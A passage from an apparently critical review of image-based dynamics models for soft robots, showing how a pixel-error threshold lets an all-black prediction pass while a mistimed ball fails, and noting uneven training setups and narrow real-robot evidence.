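Botev and colleagues point out that a model that predicts only black images may have a lower pixel error than one that has learned the right motion but runs slightly early or late. Suppose a white ball covers 20 pixels of a black 32-by-32 image. A completely black prediction is wrong at 20 of the 1,024 pixels, an error of about 0.020. A prediction that shows the ball beside its true position, with no overlap, is wrong at 40 pixels, an error of about 0.039. The benchmark's limit was 0.025, so the black image would pass and the misplaced ball would fail.

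The models also didn't always train under the same conditions. Krauss and colleagues stopped training their first VONs early but gave the other models 300 passes through the data, three times as many. They don't say whether stopping early would have helped those models too. They also gave the oscillator models four earlier sets of pressures, but don't make clear whether the Koopman models received them. The strain model had more marks than the models it was compared with.

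The evidence from real robots is also narrow. The comparisons between VONs and Koopman models come from one laboratory's pneumatic robots, which moved in a single plane and touched nothing. The real arm in the study by Mower and colleagues moved in three dimensions, but its models learned from joint sensors instead of images. A fairer test would use video of several robots that bend in three dimensions and handle objects, with the same data and tuning effort for every model.
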